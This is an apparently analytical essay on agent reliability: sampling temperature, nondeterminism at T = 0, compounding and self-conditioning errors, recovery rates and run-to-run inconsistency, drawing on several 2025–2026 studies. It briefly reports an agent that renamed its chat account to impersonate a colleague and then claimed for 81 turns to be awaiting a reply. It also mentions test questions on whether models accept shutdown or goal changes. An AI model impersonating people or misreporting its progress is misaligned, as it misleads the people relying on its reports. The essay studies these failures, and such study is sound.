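In one example, Qwen3-32B had to make a class in the Django web framework iterable. Two runs at T = 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to this small difference in phrasing. That is plausible, but one pair of runs isn't enough to establish it,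 because the runs could also have diverged at many later points. Sampling many continuations from each version of token 94 would test whether that token changed the success rate.

DeepSWE-preview's results contradict the general claim that a lower T makes an agent more rational, if being rational means solving the task. They don't rule out every Boltzmann model, because the agent may value something other than the benchmark score. For example, an agent that valued finishing quickly could solve fewer tasks as it became more reliable at finishing quickly. Distinguishing these possibilities would require measuring how often the agent chooses each action from the same frozen states.

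### Why runs differ at T = 0

Even at T = 0, the same context may not always produce the same text, because the logits can vary slightly. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

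Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control. In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that this is the main reason the order changes. Another common explanation is that parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but the company argued that this is not the main cause.

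A change in the last digits of a logit usually has no effect. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks highest, and from then on the two runs have different contexts. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing software, relays the lab's result that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs. When the arithmetic did not depend on batch size, all the outputs matched.

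An agent's runs can also vary because a tool returns its results in a different order or takes longer than before. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of their models on their own hardware and Devstral-2 through Mistral's service, and they found variation at T = 0 in both setups.

If we read T = 0 as infinite β and two logs show different actions from the same state, the Boltzmann model implies that either the actions are exactly tied or the logs have a probability of zero. Neither conclusion would be justified if server load caused the difference.

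### Why greedy decoding is not perfect choice

Even with exact arithmetic, T = 0 would not make an agent perfectly rational. Suppose the coding agent can write three patches, and its first token determines which one it writes. At T = 1, it writes a wrong patch with probability 0.4 and each of two correct patches with probability 0.3. The agent therefore fixes the bug 60% of the time at T = 1, 53% of the time at T = 0.5 and never at T = 0. In five independent attempts, it would succeed at least once 99% of the time at T = 1, but at T = 0 it would write the same wrong patch every time.

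Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, found many questions with this pattern. They tested four models on questions from benchmarks of coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, usually drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures from 0.075 to 4.2. As T changed, the success rate on a question nearly always had a single peak. The peak was at T = 0 on some questions, while on others the model failed at T = 0 and did best at a positive temperature. Some of the questions in this second group were easy and needed only a little randomness to move the model off its wrong greedy answer.

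The success rates at T = 0 were not measured, since the lowest temperature sampled was 0.075. They are inferred from the fact that a deterministic model either always solves a question or never does. The curves measured at the sampled temperatures are enough to show that a positive temperature is often best. If T were 1/β in a single choice among answers, with a correct answer worth more than a wrong one, success could only fall as T rose.

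The best temperature also differs from question to question. Orly and colleagues call a temperature efficient for a question if the success rate at that temperature is at least half the question's peak rate. Harder questions had narrower efficient ranges, and any single temperature was efficient for fewer of them, although both effects were gradual. Orly and colleagues tested single responses without tools, so the best temperatures may not carry over to agents.

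An agent can also get stuck in a loop. After a failed edit, the context contains the patch and the error message, and the most likely next step may be to try the same patch again. At T = 0, the agent takes that step whenever it is the most likely one, even if the alternatives together are more probable. The context keeps growing, so a loop isn't inevitable, but several earlier copies of a patch can make another copy more likely.

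Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower settings may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Google can observe a great deal of use, but the guide doesn't report how often agents loop. Looping might explain part of DeepSWE-preview's drop at T = 0, though Bjarnason and colleagues did not test this.

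### Other temperature sweeps

Raising T can also fail to make an agent's ideas more varied. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model hold long conversations without a set topic. They measured variety in wording by counting distinct words, and variety in meaning by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

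In one paper, raising T from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36-fold, while the average distance in meaning between separate runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. For GPT-4-mini, the vocabulary grew 21-fold and the distance fell from 0.27 to 0.04. With both models, conversations also moved less far from their starting points. The paper describes the effects across the full temperature range as non-monotonic.

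Text at T = 2 may be largely incoherent, and an embedding model may place incoherent texts close together. The fall in distance may therefore be partly an artifact of the measure. Either way, more randomness over tokens did not make the topics of the conversations more varied. The result is also a reason to avoid extreme temperatures in the log-odds test, because most of the samples could be text that carries out no action.

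In some decisions, temperature does change the spread of choices. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tested language models on nine experiments previously run on people, such as deciding how much stock to order. The models often showed the same average effects as people, but their choices clustered on a few values while people's varied more. Adjusting the temperature and the cut-offs brought the models' distributions closer to the human ones more consistently than asking the models to explain their reasoning first.

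Even a closer match in spread would not make 1/T a measure of reliability. In experiments with repeated decisions, some models responded to uncertainty by ordering the same quantity every round, and this behavior was associated with a poorer match to people. An analyst who assumed independent Boltzmann choices would infer a high β from this consistency, even if the repeated quantity was a poor choice.

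### Whether users can still set a temperature

Some developers no longer let users change the temperature of their models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets a temperature other than the default, as Opus 4.7 did. Google has ignored the setting since Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and says future models will return an error.

Support for setting the temperature is less clear for OpenAI's models. A user's post on its developer forum, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature by default but GPT-5.5 does not, and that more of the reasoning models now accept one when reasoning is switched off. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 lists "none" as a level of reasoning effort, so it may be possible to test that model at several temperatures,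 but only when it does not reason before acting.

A setting that the service ignores is more dangerous to an analyst than one it rejects, because the requests still succeed. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores T, so a log-odds test on it would produce a plot that is flat apart from sampling noise. The analyst might then conclude that the agent's choices do not depend on T, even though the temperature never changed. Nor can a reader tell how the service sampled an agent's tokens from finding T = 0.2 in the configuration file of an agent built on this model.

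Analysts can still resample at the default temperature, but the services restrict how they can freeze a state. Anthropic requires software to return the model's reasoning blocks complete and unmodified with tool results, so the analyst has to have saved them. Google no longer accepts requests that end partway through the model's turn, so the analyst can't resample from the middle of its reasoning. Testing several temperatures is easiest on an open-weight model that the analyst runs directly, as Bjarnason and colleagues did with Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview.

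## Measuring how one error affects later steps

Resampling from a frozen state shows how often the coding agent makes an error at one step. To score a whole log, an analyst also needs to know whether an error at one step changes the chance of an error at the next. In the Boltzmann model, an error changes that chance only through its effect on the code. Researchers have tested this assumption by planting errors in a language model's history and by labelling the errors in agents' logs.

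### The baseline of independent errors

Suppose the coding agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs a mistake. The probability that it completes t steps without an error is then p^t. The 50% horizon, the number of steps at which this probability falls to one half, is ln(0.5)/ln(p), rounded up to a whole step.

| p | No error in 10 steps | No error in 100 steps | 50% horizon |
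|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same formula to argue that language models that write one token at a time are doomed. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slide gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The slide stated that this assumes independent errors. LeCun accepted that training could reduce e, but not that it could remove the problem.

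*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing repairs them. If e were 1%, the chance of a correct text would halve about every 70 tokens. A single step of an agent can take several hundred tokens, so agents that finish long tasks must either make errors much less often than this or repair most of them.

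The formula p^t can hold even when errors are not independent. Let the hazard at a step be the chance that the agent makes its first error there, given that it has made none so far. The probability of no error in t steps is always (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_t), where h_i is the hazard at step i. If the hazard is constant, this equals p^t, even if one error would make the next almost certain. Counting error-free runs therefore can't show whether errors are independent, because a run is no longer counted after its first error. Testing for independence requires data from the steps after that error.

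### Errors that grow with the square of the length

In imitation learning, a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that the model's actions influence which situations it meets next. After a mistake, it may reach situations the expert never encountered and so have no example to copy. Ross and Bagnell derive a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the number of steps.

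A bad case shows where the square comes from. Suppose the copy makes its first error with probability 0.001 per step, and then gets every remaining step wrong. It makes 4.9 wrong moves on average in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong moves. If the errors were independent, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. The chance of making at least one error is the same in both cases, about 10% in 100 steps.

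Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that copying an expert doesn't have to make lost reward grow quadratically with the number of steps. They studied training that penalises the model by minus the log of the probability it gave to the expert's action, which is also how pretraining works. Their main result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that one network handles every step, and that this network can represent the expert. For a given number of demonstrations, the bound on lost reward then grows linearly with the number of steps if each step carries its own reward. If the total reward has a fixed cap, such as 1 for a working fix, the bound doesn't grow with the number of steps.

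The experiments supported this. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss stayed flat or shrank slightly as the task got longer. For text generation, it was largely flat, but the results were more mixed.

Quadratic growth remains possible when the expert's choices are random and every step carries a reward. This probably describes pretraining better, since the training text comes from many people who do different things in the same context. But Foster and colleagues show that growth is still linear under a condition similar to recoverability, which limits how much a single wrong action can reduce the total reward if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A bad edit that the coding agent can undo with version control sets it back a step or two, while deleting the only copy of the invoices could make the whole task fail.

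These results are bounds and don't cover the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so researchers can only learn how a particular model behaves after an error by measuring it.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that gives a model the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan is a sequence of words, which the model receives one per turn. At each turn, the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

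A turn counts as correct if the new total equals the model's previous total plus the right number, even if the previous total was wrong. One error therefore doesn't automatically make later turns wrong, which makes the task useful for studying whether errors are independent.

The researchers ran Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, 100 times each. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half the runs were still free of errors by turn 15. If the error rate were constant, the model's accuracy would be at most about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy at the start. Accuracy per turn did fall as the runs went on.

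Tested separately, the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers throughout the tests. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. The main difficulty was therefore keeping track of the total, which became harder when the models also had to look up the numbers.

### Planting errors in the history

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 with a fully correct history can't be due to mistakes, and any further drop when a history of the same length contains more errors can't be due to length.

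Both effects appeared. The second, self-conditioning, is a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning has the same source as a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. A network trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of wrong answers with another wrong answer.

With a correct history, larger models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. But their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of planted errors in the history rose.

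Reasoning before each answer did help. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason first, were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. The researchers offer two explanations, which the experiment doesn't separate. The training may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may have worked on each turn more independently because the software removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the context.

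Other remedies were less successful:

- Gemma3 models that the prompt told to think step by step still got worse as the researchers planted more errors.
- Telling models to recheck their total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled up the context. It made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made mistakes in the recheck.
- Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped a lot. This works because the running total depends only on the last answer, whereas a coding agent may need a test result from thirty steps ago.

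The sampling temperature made little difference. The researchers first used T = 0.6 for Gemma3 and 0.7 for Qwen3 with thinking turned off, then repeated the runs at T = 0 and found the same trends over turns and model sizes. This comparison covers only two settings, and it tested the decline over turns but not the planted errors. Still, the decline also happens when the software always takes the top token, so unlucky draws can't be its main cause. An analyst who fitted β separately to early and late turns would get a lower value for the late ones, even though T stayed the same.

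Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something similar was involved in 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in text), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions that require tools). These figures are rough because they searched for descriptions that fitted, such as an agent repeating a mistake, and nobody reran the agents without the first mistake to see whether the later ones would still happen.

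### Tests from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a planted-error test on the frontier models of 2026. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests some of these models on building working 3D scenes in code, reports that scores fall as a task gets more stages. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth of what they scored on short tasks, while Astra in OpenAI's Codex tool declined least. Long tasks are therefore still harder for current models, but this doesn't show that one error leads to others, because independent errors would also produce a decline.

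The closest follow-up, Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), uses an older model, Qwen3-8B. The model processed a ledger of 400 records at T = 0 with thinking turned off. For each record, it had to write a running count, the sum of two numbers and whether the record's code had appeared before. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines and scored the three answers separately.

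The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. Serval then added 10 to one count in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Each of those later counts would be correct under the running-sum scoring, because the model added 1 to its previous answer. One error can affect later steps in two ways. It can persist, so that correct work based on it gives wrong results, or it can make the model more likely to make new errors. Serval's test shows persistence, and Sinha and colleagues, who planted errors, show that new errors become more likely.

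The ledger also shows how an analyst could mistake harder steps for accumulating errors. On one machine, the hazard of an error in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Part of the rise came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which were harder to recognise and could come up only late in the run. Misses did not become more common for codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, with 7 of 120 missed in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. Part of the rise also came from the model increasingly labelling new codes as repeats.

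Tool calls can trigger self-conditioning even when the environment reports the error. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested how six small models respond to a failed tool call. Every model became more likely to write exactly the same call again when the failed call and its error message were in the context. Greedy decoding reproduced the call token for token on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the context, and the content of the error message made little difference. This supports the earlier suggestion that a coding agent at T = 0 can get stuck repeating a failed patch, at least if it runs on a small model.

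### Adding recovery

Agents do repair some mistakes. A simple way to allow for this is to say that the agent is either on track or off track at each step. Let d be the chance that an agent on track derails at the next step, and r the chance that an agent off track recovers. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so the share of time off track is

d / (d + r)

If an agent goes off track with probability d at each on-track step and recovers with probability r at each off-track step, then an agent that starts on track has a d/(d + r) × (1 − (1 − d − r)^t) chance of being off track after t steps. Over many steps, this chance approaches d/(d + r). With d = 0.02, that limit is 10% if r is 0.18 and 50% if r is 0.02.

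| Recovery per step (r) | Off track at step 10 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 17% | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.18 | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first row is the p^t baseline with p = 0.98. In the last row, a 100-step task is no riskier than a 50-step one, because the agent has time to repair most of its mistakes. The rows with r = 0 and r = 0.02 are almost the same at step 10, so short runs provide very little information about recovery.

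Being off track at one step would be independent of being off track at the next only if r were 0.98, because the chance of being off track at the next step would then be 2% whether or not the agent was off track now. With r = 0.18, that chance is 2% if the agent is on track now and 82% if it is off track. So errors can be strongly dependent even in an agent that recovers quickly and spends little time off track.

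Miranda proposes fitting this two-state model and p^t to the same data to see which fits better, but his post reports no results. He expects the answer to depend on whether the language model has a reliable checker, which signals when to go back and try again. For the coding agent, the invoice bug's failing test would be such a checker.

Some mistakes are permanent, so it is useful to add a third state, "lost". Suppose that at each step, an agent that is off track recovers with probability 0.18 and is lost for good with probability 0.02. The chance of being on track then falls to 50% after about 330 steps, compared with about 34 without any recovery. Success still declines exponentially in the end, as LeCun argued, but the rate depends on irreversible errors rather than all errors.

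### How often agents recover

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) measured errors and recoveries in Qwen3-8B's ordinary runs on two sets of tool-use tasks. BFCL-v3 tests sequences of function calls, and τ²-bench has an agent help a simulated customer. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked each step that contained an explicit error and judged whether the agent later recovered from it.

| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench |
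|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% |
| Steps with an error | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| Errors that the agent later recovered from | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Runs with errors in which it recovered from all of them | 18.0% | 3.4% |

The third row gives the share of errors that the agent recovered from at any time before the run ended, while r is the chance of recovery at each step, so the row doesn't show that this agent resembles the one with r = 0.18. If ten steps remain after an error, a 2% chance of recovery at each step gives an 18% chance of recovery by the end of the run. The correct conversion depends on how many steps were left after each error, but r must be lower than the figure in the table whenever more than one step was left.

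The labels are also uncertain, because language models are worse at finding errors in long runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), model judges were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at locating the first error on the longest quarter of runs.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied errors and recoveries in 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked and finalised them for every failed run.

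Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. Adding these to the 1,184 failed runs gives roughly 1,600 runs with an error, of which about 27% succeeded. Recoveries took a median of 5 steps. A constant r of about 0.13 would produce that median but would be too high for errors in general, because the median excludes errors the agent never repaired.

Recovery seemed to depend more on whether an agent responded to a warning than on whether it received one. An error signal appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. The agent responded to a signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. These are correlations, and the failed runs may have had harder problems or less informative signals.

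Recovery also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. In the deterministic planning tasks of *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that judged one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that looked ahead at the consequences recovered wherever the first error occurred. Better models may not recover more reliably without outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard for them to correct on their own. An r measured on one model and scaffold therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to another.

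### The delay between an error and its symptom

Many errors do damage long before anything in the log looks wrong. Zhao and colleagues studied failed runs with a median length of 27 steps and found that the decisive error came at a median of step 7. The point of no return, after which the agent never got back on course, came at a median of about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. The agent often had less time to repair the error than these medians suggest. In 39% of the failed runs, there were no steps between the decisive error and the point of no return.

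In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to commit the files. Most of the steps in between would have been right if the agent had been in the repository.

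False premises of this kind caused 31% of decisive errors, more than any other cause. An analyst who scores each step by its true value would count every page written in the wrong directory as a separate mistake, although the agent made only one. Dating the error to the step where its symptom appeared would place it 21 steps too late.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from their main source, the error that led to the failure came a median of 18% of the way through the run. The failure followed a median of 5.5 steps later, and at most 126 steps later. They date the failure to the final wrong answer or the end of the run rather than its first visible sign, so their delays are not directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues.

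In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but an agent acted on it in only 7. Agents responded to some problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the original error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

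A language model made these annotations, and no human had checked them against a second reading. The step it chose was within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs, which gives the annotations some outside support. The two sets of labels also measure slightly different things. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. These turns all follow from one mistaken belief that Alex had received the message. An analyst who treated them as independent choices would wrongly see overwhelming evidence that the agent preferred waiting to finishing the task.

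### What independence means for an agent's log

Whether errors are independent depends on what the analyst includes in the state. If the state is the entire context, errors are independent given the state, because the software makes a fresh random draw for each token and earlier draws affect the next one only through the context. But the context grows at every step, so no state repeats within a run, and self-conditioning makes the error rate change with the context. The analyst therefore has no reason to expect the same β from one step to the next.

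If the state includes only the code and the test results, states can recur and a single β might be reasonable, but the errors are no longer independent. Two runs can have identical code while the context of one contains a false belief or three failed patches, and the agent in that run is more likely to make an error at the next step.

An analyst can test this on the coding agent by adapting the planted-error experiment:

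1. Find a run in which the agent wrote a bad patch and later undid it, so that the files are back to where they were.
2. Prepare three contexts to go with those files: the original one, one without the patch and its removal, and one with harmless text of the same length in their place.
3. Resample the next step many times from each, and compare how often the agent goes wrong.

Comparing the second and third contexts measures the effect of length, and comparing the first and third measures the effect of the error itself. The bad patch should be one the agent wrote, because Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore text they didn't write.

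Ordinary logs give weaker evidence. The analyst can compare the error rate just after an error with the rate just after a correct step, but difficult tasks produce many errors close together even if no error causes another. Repeated runs of the same task help separate the effect of an earlier error from the effect of task difficulty.

Dependence between steps also reduces how much we can learn from a long log. In the two-state model, the correlation between one step and the next is ρ = 1 − d − r. For estimating the share of time off track, n steps provide about as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent steps. With d = 0.02, a log of 1,000 steps is equivalent to about 110 independent steps if r is 0.18, and about 20 if r is 0.02. Dependence can also weaken evidence about goals. Ten actions that each favoured the repair goal by a factor of 3.3 gave combined odds of about 140,000 to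 1, but if all ten followed from a single belief, the true odds could be much closer to 3.3 to 1.

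## Using repeated runs to separate recurring, random and accumulating errors

Suppose the coding agent attempts 100 repair tasks, once each, and succeeds on 50. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, two runs will both succeed 50% of the time. One run per task gives about the same score in both cases, so it can't show whether the agent failed a task by chance or can't do it at all.

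### What a second run adds

For any number k, pass^k is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. If p is the agent's success probability on a task and the runs are independent, then over a set of tasks

pass^2 = average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p across tasks

The amount by which pass^2 exceeds the square of the single-run success rate therefore measures how much the tasks differ.

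| Success probability | Single run | pass^2 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every task | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.9 on half the tasks, 0.1 on the rest | 50% | 41% | 30% |
| 1 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

To estimate pass^2 from y successes in n runs of a task, we calculate the fraction of pairs of runs in which both succeeded, which is y(y − 1) / (n(n − 1)). With three successes in five runs, this is 0.3. Squaring the success rate would give 0.36. That method overestimates pass^2 on average because it also pairs each run with itself.

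METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has published tens of thousands of repeated runs. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of METR's sets of runs. They predicted about 60% if the runs were independent. Real agents can therefore be much closer to the always-or-never case than a single success rate suggests. Devstral-2's run-to-run spread on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with this. In nano-agent, the spread is 1.1 points, about half of what 500 equally difficult tasks would produce.

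Runs may agree because tasks differ in difficulty, or because the runs share conditions unrelated to the task. For example, if the test server is down for an afternoon, every run that afternoon will fail.

### Dividing error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to ask how much of a model's error recurs. The title comes from a 2023 blog post by one of the authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that as animals, people, organisations and AI models become smarter, they tend to behave less consistently. The new study came out of a research programme at Anthropic. It uses a standard decomposition from statistics:

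error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target. Variance is how much separate runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if all the error comes from variance.

Suppose the coding agent passes a test in 70% of runs, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The target is 1, so the average squared error is 0.3. The average result is 0.7, so bias² is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3 = 0.7.

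For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, because p(1 − p)/(1 − p) is p. For a set of tests, it is

(single-run rate − pass^2) / (1 − single-run rate)

This is the chance that a fresh run would pass a test that an earlier run failed. In the table above, it is 0.5 for the first agent, 0.18 for the second and 0 for the third. So an agent that becomes more reliable can also become more "incoherent". If it improves from passing each test 70% of the time to 99% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0.7 to 0.99.

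A pass-or-fail score hides some of the variation. If the agent writes a different wrong patch in every run, the score's variance is zero because every run fails. Hägele and colleagues partly avoided this on SWE-bench by recording which unit tests each patch passed. Two failed patches then count as different if they fail different tests.

For multiple-choice questions, they usually asked the frontier models for a probability for each answer, so that a model could express uncertainty. Their main measure averages the log-probabilities over runs, exponentiates them, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a question has two answers, and one run gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 while another gives it 0.2. The average is 0.5. The bias term is −ln 0.5 = 0.693, and the variance term, the mean KL divergence from the average to the two runs, is 0.223. They add up to 0.916, which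 is the mean of −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.2. Error-incoherence, the variance term's share of this total, is 0.24. Two other versions of the decomposition gave qualitatively similar results.

### The models, the tasks and the sources of variation

The frontier models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The researchers also used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters to study the effect of size. All of these date from 2025, well before the models that lead today. The models took four kinds of test:

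- multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge;
- SWE-bench Verified, with a simple command-line scaffold and a limit of 250 messages per run;
- questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being switched off or having its objectives changed;
- open-ended versions of those questions, where the researchers measured only how much the answers varied in meaning, since there was no fixed target.

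Each question got at least 30 samples. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompts used ten different sets of worked examples, with three samples for each set, so the variance includes the effect of changing the prompt.

So error-incoherence can't be used to measure T. Suppose the agent passes a test 90% of the time with one prompt and 50% with another. The variance over both prompts is 0.21, with 0.17 coming from variation between runs with the same prompt and 0.04 from the difference between prompts. T directly affects only the 0.17. In another of the paper's experiments, small networks were decoded greedily, and all the variation came from their different starting points.

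### The effect of longer runs

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions into equal groups by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with length for every frontier model and every kind of task they measured. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given length, even though the larger ones got more questions right. On SWE-bench, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise.

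An agent can make more mistakes on harder tasks without its mistakes becoming more random. If a task requires knowledge that the agent lacks, the agent will fail in every run. One reader of the paper called the finding trivially obvious, since everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but the SWE-bench result is informative because it implies that a unit test that failed on a longer task was more likely to pass in a fresh run than one that failed on a shorter task.

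Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median length and calculated error-incoherence for each half. The longer runs were much less consistent than the shorter ones, although the two halves had similar accuracy.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a short plausible argument can support only a few of the answers to a question, while a long one can support more. The pattern would then come from the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing runs by length is also a problem because length is itself a result of the run. If the coding agent wavers between two patches, that will probably make the run longer and its outcome harder to predict, even though the length didn't cause the uncertainty.

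Controlling how long models reason is a better test of whether length is the cause. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A budget may also change how a model checks its work, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, the result suggests that analysts shouldn't expect a larger budget alone to make a model less consistent.

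A high variance also does not show that many small random errors caused the failures. If one unlucky token at step 2 sends the agent to the wrong file and everything after that fails, the run adds to the variance in the same way as a run with a single slip at the end. A co-author later clarified that they had measured consistency between runs, but not whether the errors within one transcript are correlated.

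*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a related objection. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or know everything relevant and still choose badly. The post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision, then giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that remain after both changes would count as bad choices. The post's author expects lost instructions to explain most of the effect of length but reports no data.

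### The effect of model size

The results for larger models are mixed. On MMLU, error-incoherence fell with model size for Qwen3 on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. Gemma3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions.

The researchers also trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers read this as a sign that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

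The paper's third line of evidence is the survey from Sohl-Dickstein's post. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measures the opinions of eleven people, so it adds little to what we know about how AI models fail.

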